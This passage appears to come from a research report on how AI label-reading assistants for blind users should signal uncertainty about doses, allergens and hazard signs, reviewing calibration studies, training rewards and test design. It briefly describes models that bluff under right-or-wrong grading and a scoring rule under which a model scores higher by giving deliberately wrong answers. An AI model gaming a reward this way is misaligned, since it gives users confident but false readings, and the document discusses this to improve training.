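Experiments with pharmacists are more relevant to medicines, though the participants were sighted experts looking at pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled bottles with a reference picture of the right pill. They excluded anyone who needed assistive technology to use a computer. Each pharmacist did 100 mock checks alone and 100 with an AI that was right 79% of the time. The AI showed half of the pharmacists only whether the pill's colour, shape and markings matched. For the others, it also showed a chart of the probability it assigned to each possible drug.

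| Situation | Alone | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rightly rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI wrongly approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI rightly approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI wrongly rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against advice to approve a wrong pill, but the evidence for this is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the shares of correct decisions, 83.3% and 76.7%, correspond to 25 and 23 out of 30.

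The other rows are based on more cases. Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty caught more wrong pills when the AI was right, but they also rejected about 6% of correct pills that the AI had approved, compared with under 1% in the other group. Seeing the uncertainty made them more cautious overall. That extra caution is worthwhile if a rejection only leads to a second check, but not if it means someone goes without their medicine.

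False alarms did harm in both groups. When the AI wrongly rejected the right pill, pharmacists did worse than when they worked alone, even though they could see both pictures. A blind user who hears an unnecessary doubt about a correct dose has much less information to check it against.

### How blind people check answers now

Blind users already have ways of checking AI answers, and a good hedge should fit in with those checks. *Misfitting With AI*, the interview study mentioned earlier, describes these habits in detail. In late 2023, its 26 blind participants talked about apps they used daily or weekly.

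Many participants tested a new tool where they already knew the answer. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands the bar didn't sell. Participants also relied on touch and sound. When an app suggested that a packet held ice pops, one participant could feel through the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. Others could tell a can of beans from a can of tomatoes by shaking it.

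People can identify a packet by touch, but they can't read the dose that way. Participants also corrected garbled text from context, for example by hearing "dot corn" as "dot com", but context doesn't help when a medicine's strength is misread as another plausible one.

Some participants ran the same picture through a second app. This can expose an error without resolving it: one app identified an object as a clock and another identified it as a hat, so the participant still didn't know what it was. Another participant called the office phone extension that Be My AI had read out and reached a school counsellor, which showed that the number was wrong. A medicine dose can't be tested harmlessly in this way. For important matters, participants asked a sighted person they trusted.

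Users had mixed views on confidence ratings. One thought that a figure such as 80% would help them decide when to ask a person to read the text instead. Another wanted a marker at the exact place in the document where the app was unsure. A third didn't care for explanations, since "either it's working or it's not working". A marked gap in the text would probably suit all three, because it is short and the listener can act on it at once.

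*Misfitting With AI* also shows why the assistant should quote a doubtful field as printed. Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as "October 1st", when the date was 10 January. The participant could not have known there was another reading. If Seeing AI had said "The date is printed as 10/01, which could be 10 January or 1 October", the participant could have judged from context. On a medicine box, the same mistake could move an expiry date by months.

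The major commercial visual assistive tools do not indicate how reliable each answer is, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report on a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*.

### Hedges for the ear

A sighted reader can see a caveat at the bottom of a screen before reading anything else. A screen reader reads the text aloud in order, and its user may stop it as soon as they have heard what they need. In a 150-word answer read at 200 words a minute, a caveat in the last sentence comes about 40 seconds after a dose in the first, and many listeners will never hear it.

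*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) quotes Anders Søgaard, who worked on the tests of models as visual assistants described earlier, as saying that systems must signal uncertainty "in time, so that users can act on this". In speech, that means stating the doubt before the doubtful figure. A listener who stops halfway through "The strength is unclear, either 100 or 200 mg" still hears the warning, while one who stops halfway through "200 mg, although the first digit is unclear" hears only the figure.

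"Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, especially at the high speeds that experienced screen-reader users prefer, so an assistant should repeat a critical number digit by digit, as in "15 mg, one five". It should also state any doubt in words, because bold type and colour don't help a listener and a screen reader may skip brackets and question marks, depending on its settings. "200 mg (?)" would then sound exactly like "200 mg".

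The listener must also be able to tell the assistant's doubt from the manufacturer's. "These biscuits may contain nuts" could be a precautionary statement on the packet, or it could mean that the assistant couldn't read the ingredients list. Another photograph can help only in the second case. "The packet reads 'may contain nuts'" and "I can't read whether nuts are listed" make the difference clear, which is another reason to prefer the first person for the assistant's own doubts.

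### When every answer has a caveat

If an assistant ends every answer with "please verify this with a professional", users may stop listening to its hedges. "May contain" statements on food show how this could happen. When companies print them voluntarily on a large share of products, a shopper can't tell a serious risk from a legal precaution and may start to ignore both.

Suppose an assistant reads 100 labels and gets three wrong, and its user is willing to call the pharmacy about ten of them. If all 100 answers carry the same caveat, ten calls chosen at random will catch 0.3 errors on average. If the assistant hedges on only ten answers, and those include two of the three errors, calling about those ten will catch both.

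No published experiment seems to have tested how quickly blind users tire of hedges about labels. The nearest evidence again comes from pharmacists. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists rated their trust in a pill-checking AI from 0 to 100 after each simulated check. Trust moved by an average of 3 points when the AI was right and 16 points when it was wrong, so it would take several correct calls to make up for one wrong one.

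In half of the rated checks, the AI interrupted only when it disagreed with the pharmacist. The researchers report that trust fell furthest, by about 18 points, when it wrongly challenged a correctly filled bottle. The paper's counts make this doubtful, because the AI wrongly rejected 16 correctly filled bottles per pharmacist in those checks, or about 800 in total, but the 18-point average covers only 68 cases. A fall of 9 points, averaged over 769 cases, fits the design better. Even that is much larger than the typical gain in trust after a correct answer. The researchers suggest that the AI should not interrupt when its confidence is low.

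That advice doesn't transfer directly to labels, where users need to know when the assistant's confidence is low. But needless warnings can still teach users to ignore the important ones, so an assistant should hedge only when a critical field is in doubt, and it should name that field. If a soup label is slightly blurred but the flavour is clear, it should just give the flavour.

Rare hedges also have a drawback, because an answer without one sounds more certain. One of Chen and colleagues' participants judged a description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it was full of factual errors. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, however, impersonal hedges on some answers did not make people worse at catching errors in the unhedged answers. They got 33% of those questions right, the same as people who never saw a hedge. The risk of missing such errors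 is probably greater when hedges are usually accurate and people have learned to rely on them.

In its guidance for developers, Microsoft gives "I am 60% confident that…" as a sample hedge, but warns that such hedges can backfire and tells developers to test them with the people who will use the system. Tests for label reading should include screen-reader users, whom most of the experiments left out.

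### Three replies

The replies below are made up, and no experiment has compared them.

A blind user photographs a packet of biscuits and asks whether it contains nuts. The picture cuts off the right-hand side of the ingredients list after "wheat flour, sugar, palm oil, w".

A poor reply would be, "The ingredients include wheat flour, sugar and palm oil. I don't see any nuts. Please always check the packaging if you have an allergy."

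A better reply would be, "I can't tell yet, because the photo cuts off the ingredients list. So far I can read wheat flour, sugar, palm oil, then a word beginning with w. Please move the phone to the right and take another photo."

A blind listener will hear "I don't see any nuts" as "no nuts". Advice to check the packaging is useless to someone who asked because they can't read it. The better reply answers the question in its first four words and keeps the cut-off word, which shows that the list continues. It also says which way to move the phone. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* complained that Seeing AI announced which edges of a page were visible but left them to work out the direction themselves. If the visible part had listed hazelnuts, the assistant should have said "Yes, it contains hazelnuts" without hedging.

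In the second case, a user asks what strength a box of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, is. The name is clear, but the first digit of the strength is blurred and could be a 2 or a 7.

An example of a poor reply is "These are levothyroxine 75 microgram tablets. I'm about 80% confident in this reading, as the image is slightly blurry. Consult a healthcare professional before taking any medication."

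A better response would be, "I can't read the strength for certain. It's either 25 micrograms, two five, or 75 micrograms, seven five. The name, levothyroxine, is clear. Could you hold the phone still and take another photo? Or I can help you call your pharmacy."

The poor reply starts with a number, so a listener who stops there will have the wrong dose one time in five, even if the 80% is well calibrated. It also doesn't make clear whether the name is in doubt. The better reply starts with the doubt, so someone who expects 25 is less likely to take the first figure as confirmation. It gives both figures so that someone who keeps two strengths at home knows exactly what to ask. It doesn't rank them, because one may seem likelier only because it is more common.

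The third user is walking along a path and points a phone at a sign on a fence. "DANGER" and "CABLES" are legible, and a branch hides the rest.

An example of a poor reply is "The image shows a yellow sign on a metal fence with some greenery in front of it. The sign says 'Danger' and mentions cables. Part of the text is obscured, so I may be missing some information."

A better warning is "Please stop. There's a danger sign ahead about cables. A branch hides the rest of it, so I can't tell where the cables are. Ask someone nearby before you go on."

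The poor reply describes the fence and the greenery for about five seconds, during which a person walking at 1.3 metres a second covers more than six metres. The better reply starts with the hazard and gives the instruction a few words later. The review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems also lack a way to interrupt other output for a hazard, so even a well-worded warning might be delayed until that output finishes.

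In the better reply, the assistant doesn't ask for a closer photograph, as it naturally would for a packet, because the user might have to walk towards the cables to take it. It also doesn't guess the hidden words. For example, if a sticker covered the left half of a sign above a tap and left only "drinking water" visible, the assistant should say "Don't drink it yet. I can read 'drinking water', but a sticker covers the start of the sign, and the hidden word could be 'not'."

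## Training a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong

An app can instruct its model to hedge, but instructions do little if training has rewarded guessing. In the comparison of doubt signals described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL almost never answered "I don't know", even though the researchers had told it to do so when uncertain. To make the model hedge, developers have to change what training rewards.

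### Why guessing pays

Suppose glare hides the first digit of a medicine's strength, and a model that answers "200 mg" has a 60% chance of being right. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so the guess scores 0.6 points on average and "I can't read the first digit" scores zero. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than the honest reply.

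In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response when a correct answer earns a point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

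They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate a bluff above an honest admission. A developer who uses such scores to choose between two versions of a model will pick one that guesses over an otherwise identical one that abstains. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the standard way of training models to reason uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward.

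Many models also learn from people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained to predict those ratings learn the same preference. The paper cites earlier research for this and doesn't measure it for label reading. The bias could be worse there, because a rater who doesn't enlarge the photograph has little reason to prefer "I can't read the first digit" to "200 mg".

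Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers in tests and stating the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points on average, and abstaining is better.

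The earlier allergen example had a cost ratio of 1,000, so a wrong "no nuts" would lose 1,000 points and t would be about 99.9%. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and the user. The developer of a label reader knows the application, but not whether the user's allergy is mild or life-threatening.

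### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It also reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. In late 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

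The published scores also show how right-or-wrong grading hides the difference. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as its description implies, the full results for two models are roughly these:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

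On a test that counts only right answers, Claude Fable 5.1 would be nine points ahead, although it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

These figures come from questions that test recall of facts, not reading. A model that declines to name an obscure treaty may still guess at a blurred digit. Results can differ between the two tasks. On the mostly visual questions used by Kelly and colleagues, Google's models flagged fewer of their errors than Anthropic's did. The two tests didn't cover exactly the same models, but a developer still shouldn't choose a model for label reading by its results on factual questions.

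### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence along with each answer, and changed the reward. The model earns one point if the answer is right, minus the squared gap between its stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

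The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the reward is highest when the model states its true accuracy. The table shows the rewards for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average under right-or-wrong grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
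| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

When a model's confidence is accurate, its average score is p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. This score rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other scoring rules lose this property. If the researchers had used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared gap, a model that was 50% sure of "200 mg" would score an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. It could score 0 by answering "banana" with 0% confidence, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is exactly right. Under that rule, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than the model's best guess whenever the model is less than about 65% sure. Damani and colleagues warn that training on calibration alone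 can have the same effect.

The squared gap has its own weakness near certainty, where the thresholds for allergens lie. If a model is right 99% of the time but states 99.9%, it makes ten times as many errors as that confidence implies, yet the overstatement lowers its average reward by only 0.00008 points per answer. Such a small loss provides almost no training signal to correct the error. The reward can teach a model to distinguish 60% from 95%, but a developer can't rely on it to make a stated 99.9% accurate.

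This method trains the model to output its confidence as a number, so the app can apply a strict threshold to a dose and a loose one to a soup flavour without retraining the model. A fixed penalty lacks this advantage because it trains the model to abstain at a single threshold.

### What the reward achieved on text

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs in a third of the examples and both in another third. The model had to detect when information was missing, as an assistant reading a label would if the photograph cut off half the ingredients.

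Calibration error here is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence, and a perfect score is zero.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
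| Right or wrong, minus the squared gap | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The model's confidence became almost perfectly calibrated on the task it had trained on, though its accuracy was about one point lower. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the token probabilities of the model trained on right-or-wrong grading, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.72.

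The training algorithm can also limit what a model learns. Damani and colleagues used one that samples several answers to each question, compares their rewards, and makes the better answers more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If every sampled answer states 95%, the model can't learn whether stating 60% would earn a better reward.

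*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds a separate statement of confidence in the reasoning that led to the answer.

### Extending the reward to pictures

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) adapted the method to vision-language models. Their model describes the picture and gives a confidence score for the description, then reasons towards an answer and gives a confidence score for the reasoning. Software combines the two scores using a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower score. If visual confidence is 0.3 and reasoning confidence is 0.9, the combined score is 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average.

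This split would be useful for labels because it could distinguish "I may have misread the ingredients" from "I read the ingredients but may be wrong that one of them contains milk".

Training a model to state its visual confidence is difficult because the training data doesn't record whether each description is correct. The researchers estimated correctness by hiding a random 80% of the image and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. A small change suggests that the words came from the model's language prior rather than the picture. They combined this measure with one of how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible words, and rewarded the model for stating a visual confidence close to the combined score.

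The estimate is rough, with an AUROC of 0.75 on 1,500 descriptions that another AI model had marked right or wrong. It may also be too low for routine wording that the model read correctly, since a model would predict "day" after "twice a" with or without the picture.

Training on 12,000 visual reasoning problems cut the average calibration error of the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 0.421 to 0.098 across 13 benchmarks. Training with Damani and colleagues' simpler reward cut it to 0.167. Accuracy was 73%, compared with 70% for the simpler reward. Asking for two confidence figures without separately rewarding the visual one left the error at 0.164.

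The most relevant result for labels comes from a test in which researchers removed the pictures from visual mathematics problems but kept the questions.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Average confidence with the picture | Average confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 70% |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 94% | 53% |
| Separate visual confidence | 83% | 22% |

When someone photographs the front of a packet and asks about allergens, the model also can't see what it is being asked about. This case is harder because the front is full of text that could make an invented answer seem well founded. The benchmarks mostly test geometry, diagrams and general reasoning, so the calibration figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated a model is on small print.

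### Leaving unreadable characters blank

The study closest to label reading is *Seeing is Believing?*, which introduced a test called KIE-HVQA. It has 2,000 training samples and 400 test questions about damaged documents, including receipts and made-up identity cards. The researchers list prescriptions among the documents but report no separate score for them.

Software blurred or covered characters in the part of each image that held the answer. The researchers classed each character as legible, partly hidden but recoverable, or completely hidden. In their example, "Beautiful", the "e" is partly hidden and the "ti" is completely hidden. A model should list the clear and unclear characters, then give the text with spaces for the unreadable ones, as in "Beau&nbsp;&nbsp;ful".

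The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples of reasoning about damaged text. They then trained it with a reward that adds up three similarity scores, for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final text. Each score is:

similarity = 1 − (number of character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

If the model fills in the missing letters and writes "Beautiful", two of the nine characters differ from the target, so the similarity falls to 0.78. The model loses reward even if "Beautiful" was the word originally printed. This is the right incentive for a dose, because rewarding a lucky guess would teach the model to guess again. But the loss is small. Inventing the hidden first digit of "200 mg" changes one character in six, and inventing one ingredient in a long list would change an even smaller share. For labels, the reward should give critical fields far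 more weight.

All the scores below are similarities out of 100, not shares of correct answers.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned and trained with the reward | 55 | 61 | 57 | 58 |
| The same model, fine-tuned only | 50 | 57 | 50 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 36 | 32 | 30 |

The researchers describe the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy", but the scores don't measure how often each model invented a character, because the score for unclear characters combines reading the recoverable ones with leaving out the unreadable ones. GPT-4o's 23 for clear characters is suspiciously low for a model that reads ordinary documents well. It probably had trouble with the unusual answer format, which the trained model had practised. The size of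 the gain over the original Qwen model is also uncertain, because the paper prints identical scores for the small and the 72-billion-parameter version.

The comparison between different rewards is more convincing, because those models had all practised the format. The model rewarded only for clear characters scored 44 on unclear ones, compared with 61 for the model trained with the full reward. Training a model to read legible text well does not teach it how to handle unclear text. The full training barely changed performance on three standard reading tests.

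Synthetic damage is easy to produce and lets researchers know exactly which characters are hidden, but a model trained on it may learn to recognise the software's blur instead of unreadable print. Real photographs have glare, creases and curved surfaces, and they cut off whole lines without leaving a smudge. The researchers also relied largely on other AI models to decide whether damaged characters were still visible, although, as described earlier, people can read some text that models can't.

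A space is also a poor way to mark an unreadable character in a dose. If the 2 in "25 mg" is hidden, the output is a space followed by "5 mg", and a program that trims spaces leaves "5 mg", a wrong dose that looks valid. If the space is in the middle of a number, a screen reader may not announce it. The model or the app should replace the space with a word such as "unclear".

### "I am sure" and "I am unsure"

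A simpler method, R-Tuning, needs no reward. The developer has the model answer many questions, adds "I am sure" to the right answers and "I am unsure" to the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The model learns to add one of the two phrases itself.

Yao and colleagues tried this training on text in images. The average results, given earlier, were unimpressive, but results varied widely between kinds of material. The shares below are calculated from the study's published scores.

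| Model | Test material | Answers marked "I am sure" | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Broad OCR test | 64% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Charts, maps and web pages | 75% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Everyday scenes and documents | 96% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 | Broad OCR test | 92% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 | Charts, maps and web pages | 76% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 | Everyday scenes and documents | Nearly all | 56% |

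In three of the six cases, most of the answers that the model was "sure" of were wrong. Yao and colleagues count two of the six as failures, which they attribute to unstable training and sensitivity to the ratio of right to wrong answers in the training data. An app that spoke these phrases aloud would be worse than one that said nothing about its confidence, because hearing "I am sure" encourages people not to check the answer.

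The two phrases would be too coarse for doses even if the training worked perfectly. Suppose a model reads a certain kind of smudged digit correctly 55% of the time. The developer would label 55% of those readings "sure" and 45% "unsure". A model that has learned this ratio and outputs the more likely phrase will output "I am sure" every time, so the phrase means only "more likely right than wrong". The app could avoid this by comparing the probability the model assigns to "sure", here 0.55, with the threshold for that field.

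### Tying the wording to measured accuracy

Developers can also use a model's measured accuracy as the training target for its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues describe how Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 this way in 2022. If the model gets 70 of 100 similar questions right, the target is 70% for all 100, so a lucky guess is not labelled as knowledge.

A model can also be trained to express its uncertainty in words. Mielke and colleagues used a probe to estimate how likely an answer was to be right, and trained the model to word its reply accordingly. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues based the reward on how confident an answer sounded to a simulated listener. This approach suits label reading because a reply such as "It looks like 200 mg" may sound more certain than its developer intended. To be useful for blind users, the simulated listener would also have to stop listening partway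 through a reply, as people do.

For labels, a developer could measure accuracy separately for each critical field and each kind of damage. If the model reads strengths under mild glare correctly 99.9% of the time, the target reply would give the strength without a hedge. If it is right 70% of the time and nearly all its errors come from confusing 100 mg with 200 mg, the target reply would give both strengths.

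These measurements go out of date as training improves the model. It may learn to read a photograph that it used to misread, but the old target still trains it to hedge. Damani and colleagues suggest that their reward may generalise better partly because it scores the model's current answers, so the model's confidence has to change as its accuracy changes.

### Building training pairs from labels

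To teach a model to hedge on labels, a developer needs pairs of photographs that differ in one critical field. No published study appears to have trained a model this way on medicine or food labels, but methods for making the training data exist. Yao and colleagues used white boxes and added noise to make the altered test images mentioned earlier, and had Gemini write the questions about missing text. *Seeing is Believing?* shows how to find and damage individual characters.

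The set below could come from one box of 200 mg tablets and a copy edited to read 100 mg.

| Photograph | Target reply |
|---|---|
| Sharp, original box | "200 mg" |
| Sharp, edited box | "100 mg" |
| Either box, first digit slightly blurred but readable | The printed strength, with no hedge |
| Either box, first digit completely hidden | "The strength ends in 00 mg, but I can't read the first digit" |
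| Either box, sharp strength but blurred logo | The printed strength, with no hedge |
| The back of either box, with no strength in view | "This side doesn't show the strength" |

Training on the edited box teaches the model to read the digit instead of recalling the usual strength. Developers can make similar pairs by changing "micrograms" to "milligrams", moving a decimal point, removing "not", or replacing "may contain" with "contains".

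When the first digit is completely hidden, the two boxes look the same, so they must have the same target reply. A developer who hides the digit but keeps the original answers will reward the model for saying "200 mg" about one picture and "100 mg" about an identical one. The model can't distinguish the pictures, so it will learn to give whichever answer is more common in the training set.

Without the blurred-logo example, a model could learn to hedge on any blurred photograph. A crease through the cooking instructions serves the same purpose for ingredients lists. The developer should also crop some lists just before an allergen and others just before a harmless ingredient, and give both the same target response, saying that the list is incomplete.

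People who see only the altered photograph should decide whether a field is readable, since someone who already knows the answer will tend to see it in the photograph. Their judgement isn't enough to decide when the model should hedge, because the model may fail on a field that people can read. If the training target for that field is an answer without a hedge, training rewards the model for guessing. One solution is to use the pairs to teach the form of the reply and then apply the squared-gap reward to the model's own readings, so that its confidence reflects its own errors.

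### Side effects of the training

**Needless abstention.** In Yao and colleagues' comparison, Gemma's trained judge was far too cautious. On charts, maps and web pages, it released only about a third of the answers, and 14% of those were wrong. Of the answers it withheld, 42% were right. An app that withheld answers this often would send many people to the pharmacy with questions it could have answered.

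The mix of training photographs can also make a model hedge too often. Suppose a certain kind of smear appears in every photograph with an unreadable dose and in 5% of those with a readable one. If half of the training photographs are unreadable, a smeared photograph has a 95% chance of being unreadable. If only 5% of users' photographs are unreadable, that chance is 51%. A model that learned from the training mix would therefore hedge on many smeared photographs it could read. Developers need plenty of damaged examples to teach hedging, but they should then adjust the model's confidence using a set of photographs with a realistic share of unreadable doses.

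A model can learn hedging as a style, for example by adding "I'm not certain" whenever the question mentions medicine. Written examples of good hedges could encourage this, because copying their tone is easier than detecting a missing digit. Some indirect evidence suggests that a model can express doubt without stating its confidence accurately. When Damani and colleagues instructed the model trained on right-or-wrong grading to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the squared gap had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip this analysis. Testers can check for a learned style with pairs of photographs, one showing a field and the other hiding it, since the model should hedge only when the field is hidden.

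Fine-tuning can also make the model worse at its main task. Before training one version of their model for mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by another model. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 44%, compared with 51% for the version trained without this step. A label reader that hedged well but misread more labels might be no safer.

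Two studies found that trained models were less well calibrated on unfamiliar material. In Damani and colleagues' study, calibration error rose from 0.03 on the training task to 0.21 on other tests. Xiao and colleagues' 4B model had an error of 0.03 on new problems from the collection it had trained on, but 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, a test that needs broad knowledge. Training had reduced the error on that test from 0.47, but a stated confidence of 90% was still unreliable.

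None of these studies changed the camera, the script or the type of package while keeping the task the same, so how much calibration worsens on labels is unknown. A model trained on flat English boxes could be well calibrated on those but overconfident about a curved bottle in Thai, and its stated confidence would not reveal the problem. Until developers have checked the model's calibration on a new script or package type, the app should ask for a second source before giving a dose or ruling out an allergen, however confident the model is.

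## Testing whether the hedging can be trusted

After training, a developer needs to know whether the assistant hedges on the labels it misreads and answers plainly on the ones it reads correctly. No published test appears to measure this for doses and allergens in users' own photographs. The test proposed below combines methods researchers have so far used separately.

### Building the test set

People who rely on such an assistant should take the photographs, in their own kitchens and in shops. Unlike Garg and colleagues, the developer should keep the unreadable photographs, because the assistant ought to hedge on those.

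If glare covers a digit, nobody can read that digit from the photograph. The test set's annotators therefore need the package itself or sharp pictures of every side. For each critical field, they record the printed text, whether the photograph includes it, and whether people who see only the photograph can read it. Pharmacy labels carry patients' names, so the developer needs permission to use the labels and should cover the names.

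Users' photographs will contain few of the rare, dangerous cases, so the developer has to add some.

| Addition | Example | Correct reply | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | One box photographed with and without glare on the strength | The strength for the clear photo, a hedge for the other | Hedging on every medicine, or on none |
| Altered dose | A box of 200 mg tablets with a new label that reads 300 mg | "300 mg" | Giving the usual strength from memory |
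| Altered ingredient | A well-known plain biscuit with hazelnuts added to its list | A reply that names hazelnuts | Giving the usual recipe from memory |
| Missing panel | The front of a packet, with a question about nuts | "This side doesn't show the ingredients" | "I see no nuts" |
| Several languages | The same product in English, Polish and Thai packaging | The same facts each time | Overconfidence in one language |

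To make the altered packages, the developer can print a new label, stick it on an empty box and photograph it. Editing the picture is quicker but can leave a digit sharper than its surroundings and so easier to read than a real one. None of these products should appear in the training data.

Results should be reported separately for each language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages in text-only models, suggests that for languages other than English, a model's final layer gives a poor signal of confidence because English dominates the training data.

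### Scoring the replies

Software can compare most replies with the recorded text, but it needs a separate rule for each type of field. Jin and colleagues used such rules to match invoice values to the printed page, with some tolerance for numerical differences and a standard format for dates. A rule for doses should accept "500 micrograms" for "0.5 mg" but allow no difference in the amount. For allergens, "contains nuts" should count as an error if the packet reads "may contain nuts".

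| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Error per critical field | Wrong readings of that field | All readings the assistant gave of it |
| Missed-allergen rate | Replies that leave out or deny the allergen | All packages that list it |
| Needless abstention | Readings the assistant withheld | All fields that people could read in the photograph |
| Unsupported answers | Readings given without a hedge | All fields that were unreadable or out of view |

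Suppose the test includes 200 packages that list milk. The assistant names milk on 150, says it can't tell on 46, and answers "no milk" on four. Its missed-allergen rate is 2%. If the list was readable on 30 of the 46, those 30 count as needless abstentions.

An assistant that always abstains would miss no allergens, so the missed-allergen rate means little without the rate of needless abstention. Evaluators should count replies such as "either 100 mg or 200 mg" separately and report how often one of the two is the printed strength.

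### The same accuracy with twelve times the danger

Overall accuracy can hide dangerous errors, as it did with the two allergen classifiers described earlier. Hansen, Setia and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Language Model-based Food Safety Support*, found the same problem with vision-language models. They showed four models pictures of food and asked, "Is this safe to eat?" They call an answer of "safe" about rotten food a false positive. The equivalent error in an allergen test, missing an allergen, is usually called a false negative because the test looks for the allergen. A developer comparing studies therefore has to check which answer counts as positive in each.

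The first task used 120 pictures, half of fresh food and half of rotten food. The last two columns below are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Accuracy | Called rotten food safe | Gave no verdict | Called fresh food unsafe | Wrong among its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPercep | 87.5% | 13 | 0 | 2 | 13% |
| ChatGPT-4 Vision | 84.2% | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.2% | 12 | 4 | 3 | 13% |
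| LLaVA-OneVision | 46.7% | 16 | 44 | 4 | 26% |

ChatGPT and Gemini had the same accuracy, but Gemini called rotten food safe 12 times and ChatGPT once. Abstentions lower accuracy as much as wrong verdicts do, and nearly all of ChatGPT's failures were abstentions.

The second task used 352 time-lapse pictures of food spoiling, and a majority of five people set the cutoff for "safe". Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT (81% against 71%) but gave more false "safe" verdicts (20 against 14), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast between ChatGPT and VisPercep is clearer, because VisPercep was also 71% accurate but gave 96 false "safe" verdicts.

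All four models are old, and judging mould is a different task from reading print, so the results don't show which current model is safer for reading labels.

### When perfect calibration hides overconfident doses

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against stated confidence, with one point for each group of readings that have similar confidence. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

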